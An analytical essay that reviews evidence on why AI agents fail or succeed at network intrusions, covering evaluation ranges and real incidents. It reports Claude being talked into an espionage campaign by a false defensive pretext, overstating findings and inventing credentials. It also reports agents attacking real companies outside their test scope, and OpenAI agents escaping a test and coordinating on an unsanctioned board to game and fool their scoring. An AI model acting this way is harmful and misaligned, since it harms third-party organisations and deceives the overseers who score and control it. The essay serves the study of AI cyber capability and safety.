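Sonnet 3.5 never attacked anything. It spent a long time exploring the machine it started on, where it searched for files with "password" in the name and got stuck trying to read local files. It concluded that it was in a "highly restricted environment" and quit without scanning the network that held its targets.

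Sonnet 4.5 scanned the web server in about two minutes. It identified the program running there, recalled a serious flaw in it (the one behind the real breach), and wrote a working exploit from scratch. On the server it found keys to the database machines. It couldn't reach those machines directly, so it copied the data out through the server.

Sonnet 4.5 didn't repeat Sonnet 3.5's mistake. Anthropic says this is because Sonnet 4.5 had the knowledge to recognise the flaw and the skill to exploit it, and that Sonnet 3.5 lacked that skill "entirely". But Sonnet 3.5 quit before it found a server to attack, so its run is no evidence of what it would have done with one.

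There is some evidence that Sonnet 3.5 could have managed this, because an agent using it wrote working exploit code in one of Singer and colleagues' ablations. But the toolkit had already given that agent the target machine and the scan results for it. Giving Sonnet 3.5 the scan results and an ordinary shell on the Equifax network would have been a fairly easy way to test Anthropic's explanation.

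Anthropic's remarks on strategy are also hard to reconcile. It says that Sonnet 3.5 lacked strategic direction, but also that the model's success with Incalmo suggests it could reason strategically once the toolkit handled the details. The toolkit may have supplied some of the strategy too. It offers only five tasks, one of which is scanning, and the model has to name a target network to scan. An agent choosing from those tasks is unlikely to spend the whole run searching its own machine.

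Sonnet 3.5's failed run may not have been typical. Singer and colleagues' first count covered commands from three models, including Sonnet 3.5, and almost all the correct commands were scans that found machines. The other two models could have run most of those scans, or Anthropic's prompt may have been less clear about where the targets were.

Sonnet 4.5's success also left two older explanations untested. Singer and colleagues had found that agents had only fragile control of the machines they captured. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have sent each command through the original hole in the web server, so it had no separate connection to lose. Anthropic had also said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to stop after copying part of the data. Anthropic lists "2+ database files" for Sonnet 4.5, compared with all 48 for Sonnet 3.5 with the toolkit. Under the rule Anthropic used for Claude 3.7, a run that copied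 two files would have counted as a failure.

### How much two successes in five can show

Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 5% to 85%. An attacker who made five attempts would get in at least once about 23% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and almost always if it were 85%.

Anthropic doesn't say how many trials Sonnet 3.5 had, and the comparison depends on that number. If Sonnet 3.5 also had five and failed them all, the two models succeeded twice in ten attempts. If those two successes were placed at random among the ten attempts, there would be a 22% chance of both going to Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 3.5 had failed 30 times, the chance would be under 2%.

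The improvement is still probably real, because four other models from that period had reached less than 1% of the required states on the Equifax network with a shell, but its size is unclear. Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine ranges Anthropic tried, and Anthropic doesn't say what stopped it there. It could have quit early like Sonnet 3.5, failed to recognise a flaw, or got lost among the machines.

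### OpenAI's ranges through 2025

OpenAI's record is longer and covers more networks. In April 2025, o3 solved neither of two ranges unaided, and in August gpt-5-thinking solved none of five. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) introduced new scoring that gives a model 16 attempts at each range and counts a pass if one succeeds. A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) covered 11 ranges. Neither card mentions hints. A dash means OpenAI gives no result for that model.

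| Range | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Privilege Escalation | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Basic Command and Control | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Azure SSRF | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Online Retailer | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Taint Shared Content | – | – | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |
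| Coffee Roasters | – | – | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Printer Queue | – | – | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Financial Capital | – | – | – | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| HTTPS Oracle | – | – | – | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Leaked Token | – | – | – | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Medium Command and Control | – | – | – | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A single change from "fail" to "pass" means little under this rule. An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts will pass 56% of the time, so two equally good models could easily get different results. The results on Azure SSRF and Online Retailer are more convincing, because three models in a row failed each test and the next three passed. If all six models had the same chance of passing a test, that pattern would have at most a 1 in 64 chance of occurring.

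In the simulated shop, Online Retailer, o3 got stuck trying to run its own code on the web server, even with hints. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed the range, so it presumably got past that step at least once, but OpenAI doesn't say how. The model may have known more about that kind of weakness, made fewer mistakes in the commands it sent through the tunnel, or tried for longer.

Taint Shared Content had looked like the best test of whether a model could link several weaknesses. All three newest models passed it in December. But OpenAI had removed the range in November during what it calls a "calibration reconfiguration", and it doesn't say whether the range had changed when it came back. The newest models may therefore have passed a different test from the one gpt-5-thinking failed.

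OpenAI says long command outputs used to fill a model's context, and it attributes the general improvement to compaction, which lets GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carry its work over into a fresh one. This is in effect a new explanation for the older failures. In August, OpenAI had said that gpt-5-thinking's runs were too short. That might be the same problem if the runs ended when the context filled up, but OpenAI doesn't connect the two. Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction and found it no better than GPT-5. This fits OpenAI's explanation, though Irregular's challenges were different from OpenAI's.

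### Passes that turned back into failures

Both GPT-5.2 models failed the Financial Capital and HTTPS Oracle ranges, which the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed. OpenAI notes this regression for GPT-5.2-Codex but doesn't explain it. GPT-5.2-Codex can also use compaction to avoid running out of context, so that was evidently not enough to pass these two ranges.

The newer models may not have lost any skill. If all three models have a 5% chance of success on each attempt, exactly one will pass a given range about a third of the time. Publishing the number of successes out of 16, instead of only pass or fail, would have made it easier to tell a lost skill from bad luck.

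GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve Leaked Token, but it used an attack path that OpenAI hadn't intended. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also got part of the way by exploiting an unintended misconfiguration. OpenAI scored that result as "partial" in November and as a failure in December. GPT-5.2-Codex may never have encountered whatever stopped earlier runs on the intended route, so the same obstacle could still stop any agent that takes that route.

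Medium Command and Control is more informative about footholds because it combines two tasks that other ranges test separately. The agent has to reach its target through another machine, over an unstable connection, and then gain full control of the target. All three of the newest models passed both the range that tests connections and the range that tests gaining control, but each failed all 16 attempts at the combination. OpenAI calls this range the most sophisticated in the November set but doesn't explain the failures.

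Singer and colleagues' explanation about fragile footholds would fit, since an agent that loses its connection halfway has to notice and rebuild it. Ordinary compounding of failures would also fit. A model that completes each half in 20% of its attempts will complete both in 4%, and will fail 16 times in a row about half the time. OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by running the same range with a stable connection.

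OpenAI also warns that its ranges have fewer distractions than a real network, which makes the best path easier to find. Poor route-finding was among the most common explanations for earlier failures, but these ranges may hardly have tested route-finding. OpenAI did add some distractions to one range, Coffee Roasters, and all three of the newest models passed it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes none of these ranges, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would pass Medium Command and Control. OpenAI had switched to testing models on finding and exploiting flaws in real software, and it retired two of its older cyber tests because they had become too easy.

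### Isolated attacks and whole scenarios

Irregular kept testing OpenAI's models on both isolated network attacks and long scenarios that a model must complete from start to finish. The table gives the average success rates.

| Model | Isolated network attacks | Whole scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29% | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 37% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 27% |
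| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 59% |

The mix of challenges changed over time, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, attempted only the medium and hard challenges.

Even so, the two columns can help test the claim that models fail because they can't chain steps together. If a whole scenario were a chain of 20 steps, each about as hard as one isolated challenge, GPT-5.2-Codex would complete 1% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol 29%, which is close to what Irregular found. On this simple model, neither agent is especially weak at chaining. They make ordinary mistakes on individual steps, and over 20 steps at least one mistake is likely.

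The same calculation predicts 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59%. Something else may have been stopping it, perhaps trouble with planning, recovering from a wrong turn, or staying hidden (it succeeded in only 52% of Irregular's evasion challenges). But a true success rate of 97.4% per step would also give 59% over 20 steps, and a model with that rate could still get a perfect score on a small set of challenges. The number 20 is also a guess chosen to fit the results, and one isolated challenge can involve several steps.

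GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but neither Irregular nor OpenAI explains why the remaining runs failed. For those nine scenarios, an explanation has to account for why a model that can do the whole task sometimes fails. The transcripts of the failed scenarios should make the reason fairly easy to determine, because Irregular designed these scenarios to involve planning, adapting and recovering from setbacks.

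### Gemini on the old challenges and the harder set

By late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of the 12 hard challenges that Google DeepMind had given Gemini 2.0 Flash, so any errors it still made rarely kept it from eventually solving a challenge.

The limits and the scaffold had also changed, so the scores can't show whether syntax errors, generic strategies or loops had held the older model back. An agent with a higher limit can loop more and still succeed, and one that gets several chances to correct a tool call may make just as many syntax errors as before without failing because of them. To find out, Google DeepMind would have needed to count loops and faulty commands in both models' transcripts and give both models the same limits.

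Gemini 3 Pro still solved none of the 13 end-to-end challenges in the harder set. Either something else prevents longer attacks, or the same errors cause failure again because a longer attack has more steps where they can occur. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex had similar results at about the same time, solving most of Irregular's isolated network attacks but none of the scenarios.

### The completions of 2026

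AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines spread over four separate parts of a network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI reported that the model averaged 22 steps over ten runs, but that average includes three complete runs, which account for 96 of the 220 total steps. The seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only a little more than the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged.

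AISI doesn't identify the steps where the seven runs stopped. An obstacle around the middle of the range may have stopped both models, with Mythos Preview usually finishing once it got past it, but an average of 18 could also come from runs that stopped at many different points. AISI says that more tokens would probably have helped, so length may explain some of the failures.

Some of the apparent progress from older models to newer ones also comes from higher token limits. AISI let Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o use up to 10 million tokens, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview up to 100 million. AISI partly addresses this by plotting each model's progress against tokens used, so readers can compare models at the same token count. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish anything similar for their own ranges.

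Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the original's release. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes AISI as saying that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

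The rise from three completions to six on The Last Ones could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur more than a third of the time.

The Cooling Tower result is more useful because AISI had specified that Mythos Preview got stuck before it reached the industrial equipment. A later version got through the ordinary IT sections and, at least sometimes, finished the industrial part too. AISI's caution looks sensible in hindsight, although the newer version may have improved at both parts.

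In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed Zero Energy, its hardest range, in every run that finished. Twelve successes out of twelve are much stronger evidence of reliability than two out of five, because an agent with a success rate below about 78% would be unlikely to succeed twelve times in a row. If the attack took 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, a 78% success rate would require more than 99% reliability at each step, counting a step as successful if the agent corrects any mistakes it makes.

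GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). But The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it nearly finished The Last Ones, so it can carry out most of a long attack on a weakly defended network. It probably had trouble finding a way into Zero Energy, because AISI had planted no weaknesses there and had added stronger security controls.

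GPT-6 Astra also outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol when Irregular asked models to attack real software and hardware, solving 86 of 226 challenges to Sol's 34. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its ranges before. This may explain their success, but the explanation would be stronger if AISI had also said how often GPT-5.6 Sol tried to build tools and what happened when it did.

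Run times are a good reason to be careful with older explanations. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4. With a 24-hour limit, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures. Someone reading those unfinished transcripts would have seen many failed attempts and could reasonably have blamed the model's planning or memory, even though it would have completed the attack with more time.

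The range also left some abilities untested. No security team was watching the network, as Thesis9 notes, so an agent did not need to avoid detection. A failed command used up some time and tokens but never got the agent removed from the network. The repeated commands and irrelevant scans that earlier studies counted might matter much more against defenders who respond to alerts.

### Which failures anyone has looked at again

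Of the researchers here, only Singer and colleagues counted the same errors in two successive sets of models. Irrelevant commands and wrongly executed commands were not clearly less common in the second set. The comparison is loose because the second set included the older GPT-4o and the marking rules had changed slightly.

Researchers have also found some of the other named problems in recent models, though on different tests. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 still benefited from a memory component. In the failed runs from Lovelace and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 kept returning to parts of a machine it had already examined.

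For most of the remaining explanations, the only later evidence is a better score.

| Named failure | Later result | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting before scanning the target (Sonnet 3.5) | Sonnet 4.5 scanned the target on the same network | Mistake absent from the run Anthropic describes; reason untested |
| Irrelevant and wrongly executed commands (several models) | No clear fall in a second count | Still common in mid-2025 models |
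| Losing track of what the agent has found (several systems) | Memory still helped GPT-5.2 | Still a problem on one network |
| Syntax errors, generic strategies and loops (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges | Presumed less harmful; no counts for either model |
| Struggling to chain steps (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Mythos Preview completed a 32-step network | Presumed gone; different network and a much larger budget |
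| Stopping after copying part of the data (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Sonnet 4.5 copied two or more files | Not re-examined |
| Failing to run code on the shop's web server (o3) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed the range | Obstacle overcome; reason unknown |
| Ending runs too soon (gpt-5-thinking) | Later models passed the same ranges | Presumed gone; no run lengths published |
| Losing control of captured machines (several models) | Three models failed the range with an unstable connection | Not re-examined |

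Two Astra models completed the attack on the Zero Energy network in a total of 23 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI could compare these successful runs with Sol's failed ones by counting repeated commands, forgotten credentials and abandoned machines per hour of running time. This could show which errors the Astra models had stopped making and which they still made even when they completed the attack.

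## What intrusions into real systems showed about the explanations

The failures described so far all happened in tests, so some may be due to oddities of the simulated networks. Since late 2025, developers have also described cases in which their models attacked real organisations. The developers mostly explain how the attacks succeeded, but also mention some of what went wrong.

### False credentials in an espionage campaign

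Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. They persuaded Claude to take part by posing as security firms doing defensive testing.

According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

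Inventing a password and losing one are different failures that need different remedies. Software could catch many false credentials by recording a password only after a successful login. Anthropic says Claude tested stolen credentials and worked out which services they opened, so it could already do part of this check. A false claim that a document is valuable would be harder to catch automatically.

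Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude invented credentials or whether the invented credentials ended any of the intrusions. It also doesn't explain why the attackers failed to get into most of their targets.

### Records kept outside the model

The attackers' software gave small tasks to separate Claude agents, kept track of the attack and combined results from different sessions, much as Incalmo's database did on simulated networks. Claude also wrote files listing the services and credentials it had found, which let the operators resume after an interruption.

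The campaign therefore can't show whether Claude would have lost track of a long attack without the files and software that recorded its progress. Anthropic says that Claude kept its operational context for several days, but this probably depended on them. The campaign suggests that an agent's tendency to lose track is a poor safeguard, since attackers can supply a record themselves. But a record also preserves mistakes, so if Claude wrote a false password into a file, the next session could treat it as correct.

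Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It published no transcripts or technical traces that outsiders could check. Some outside security researchers publicly doubted the figure.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how the intrusion would have gone without people. Human operators approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and the choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The review came just before the attack, when acting on a false finding could have hurt the operation.

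### Weak passwords at real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers unintended intrusions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and services that required no login.

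In September 2026, Anthropic added a fourth incident and more detail about the runs, each of which involved 10 to 34 hours of work. In the run from the first incident that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its simulated target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then discovered a real company with nearly the same name, and within about 50 actions it was downloading the email addresses of the company's users.

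Anthropic doesn't explain the 1,800 failed actions. In July it said Claude had difficulty reaching the simulated target, while in September it said Claude attacked the target unsuccessfully. The first description could mean a fault in the test network, and the second sounds more like a problem with skill or planning.

The real company was evidently easier to attack than the simulated one, at least for this agent. An agent that can choose its target needs to find only one weak system. In another incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one. If one system in a thousand were weak enough to break into, a scan of that size would find about nine on average. Success against a weak system doesn't show that an agent has overcome whatever stopped it on a range.

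Two of the agents had lost their simulated targets for reasons that had little to do with attacking them. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut its target off from the network and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work because of another configuration mistake, and it tried seven more times. Both runs would look like ordinary failed attacks from the scores alone.

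The Opus 4.6 run also happened to test what an agent does when it can't stop early. The agent explored further, found a password on another organisation's machine and used it to gain administrator access. It never reached the flag, and quitting had been the right decision. Still, the run gives some support to the idea that agents can stop while they still have a way into a system, though one run can't show how common this is.

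### More than a thousand actions on one obstacle

A run by Claude Mythos 5, a later model, showed that an agent can keep to a plan for more than a thousand actions. Around action 67, it decided to publish a malicious software package that it expected its target to install. It spent most of the run trying to get the account it needed to publish the package, which involved trying many email providers and looking for a phone number. It published the package around action 1,400.

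At action 1,300 the agent would have looked stuck, but it was still following the plan that eventually let it publish the package, even after a context compaction. Agents therefore do not always lose track of their plans in runs this long.

Compaction may still have changed the agent's view of its situation, even though it apparently left the agent's plan intact. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Between the first and second compactions, the model almost never admitted that they might. Just after the second, it did so about 40% of the time.

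### Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into the company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They had escaped from ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. Both companies had records of the intrusion, so this case has public confirmation from a victim, unlike the espionage campaign.

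METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The table compares the incidents with the four common explanations for failed intrusions.

| Explanation | Espionage campaign | Anthropic's test incidents | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
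| Stalling in reconnaissance | Claude mapped networks and found databases | One agent scanned about 9,000 targets | Agents mapped internal systems |
| Losing credentials | None reported lost, but some invented | None reported lost | Agents shared working credentials |
| Losing footholds | Claude created a lasting account in one example | Opus 4.7 lost access when the service stopped responding | Agents set up a channel for controlling captured machines |
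| Repeating commands | Not mentioned | No count | Different agents duplicated work |

The developers mostly described the steps that worked, so if their accounts don't mention an error, that is weak evidence that it didn't occur in the attacks.

The clearest new evidence is that one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the message board, where other agents could use them. The credentials could therefore remain available after that agent's run ended. METR notes that messages on the board also survived resets of an agent's own memory to an earlier state.

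In the espionage campaign, people had built the software that kept track of the attack, while at Hugging Face the agents improvised a shared record themselves. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents had sometimes written notes into shared systems as external memory during training. Agents that would otherwise forget things may therefore be able to compensate without software built for the purpose, if they have somewhere to write notes.

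The board also spread the false belief that the scoring software would check how the agents had obtained their flags. METR understands that OpenAI never ran such a check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags for their tasks without solving them, but they didn't expect this to be enough. Much of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about or fool the check. Better memory wouldn't have corrected the belief, since the agents already remembered it.

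Repetition is also harder to interpret with so many agents. A failed request might appear a hundred times in a victim's logs because one agent kept forgetting the result, or because a hundred agents each tried it once. One of the main coordinating agents reported "too many duplicate efforts".

### Agents that rarely gave up

OpenAI had blamed some of GPT-5's failures on short runs, but it says the agents in this incident rarely gave up. The main model was an internal prototype OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The agents also had large budgets, and those with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

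The agents persisted but didn't solve the assigned tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. Some of these are probably impossible, in which case better planning or a longer run wouldn't help. OpenAI reports no comparison with the same model before its persistence training, so the incident doesn't show how much that training contributed to the intrusion.

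### The attempts that failed

OpenAI acknowledges in one sentence that its agents tried other attacks that didn't work, but doesn't say what they were or why they failed. Its timeline includes a few failed steps. For example, Hugging Face's systems denied one agent wider access, and an agent on OpenAI's own network failed to attach a disk at first but succeeded shortly afterwards. The denied request at least has a partial explanation, but it is more about the defences than any mistake by the agent.

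Hugging Face found that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack "failed" and "went nowhere" (Fortune, 2026). The agents still found a path through, much as o1 and GPT-4o made progress on their practice network despite many invalid commands. Without a breakdown of the failed actions, it's impossible to tell how many were badly written commands, sensible guesses or requests that a defence blocked.

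Whether the whole attack succeeded depends on which goal it is judged against. OpenAI says the agents completed their objectives. METR found that by July 13, the end of the period it examined, they had not achieved their aim of finding a general way to fool the scoring software. Hugging Face would call the attack a successful intrusion in either case.

### A first explanation that changed

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this explanation on transcripts, where Claude often wrote this in its reasoning. After experiments, Anthropic concluded in September that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

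The researchers replayed the run from several points with altered evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, they added signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then noted that the systems might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the real internet reliably stopped it from using the original route. So a belief that the systems were simulated was at most part of the explanation.

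For longer replays, Anthropic had another Claude model generate the output of each command instead of restoring the machines. Anthropic acknowledges that this output may be unrealistic, but the method would make other explanations easier to test. Researchers could take Opus 4.7 partway through its 1,800 failed actions, give it a hint or a list of what it had tried, and see whether its next steps improved.

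Another of the experiments may be relevant to loops. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. If a few turns of an agent's own activity can weaken an instruction this much, they might also keep the agent on a tactic that isn't working, though Anthropic tested only whether the agent stayed within scope.

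### How far the real cases can be trusted

With real targets, there is no doubt about whether the network was designed for an agent to solve. OpenAI argues that the Hugging Face incident shows that the abilities measured on AISI's ranges apply in the real world. This seems broadly right, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI cited AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the unreleased prototype drove most of the intrusion. Sol's agents also had help, as one of them broke into a Hugging Face machine by reproducing a method that the attack had already used.

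Selection is a bigger problem, since these cases came to light because an attack succeeded or someone detected it. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, but it was looking for unauthorised access, so it may have left out failed attempts on real companies. The six runs it reported in July also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs tried to attack a real system. It warns that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison of its models.

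The developers also investigated themselves, with only partial outside review. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from what they published. The review covered seven agreed questions, including what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not why their attacks failed. METR didn't check OpenAI's technical report or assess how far the intrusion went. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for a separate investigation of Anthropic's incidents.
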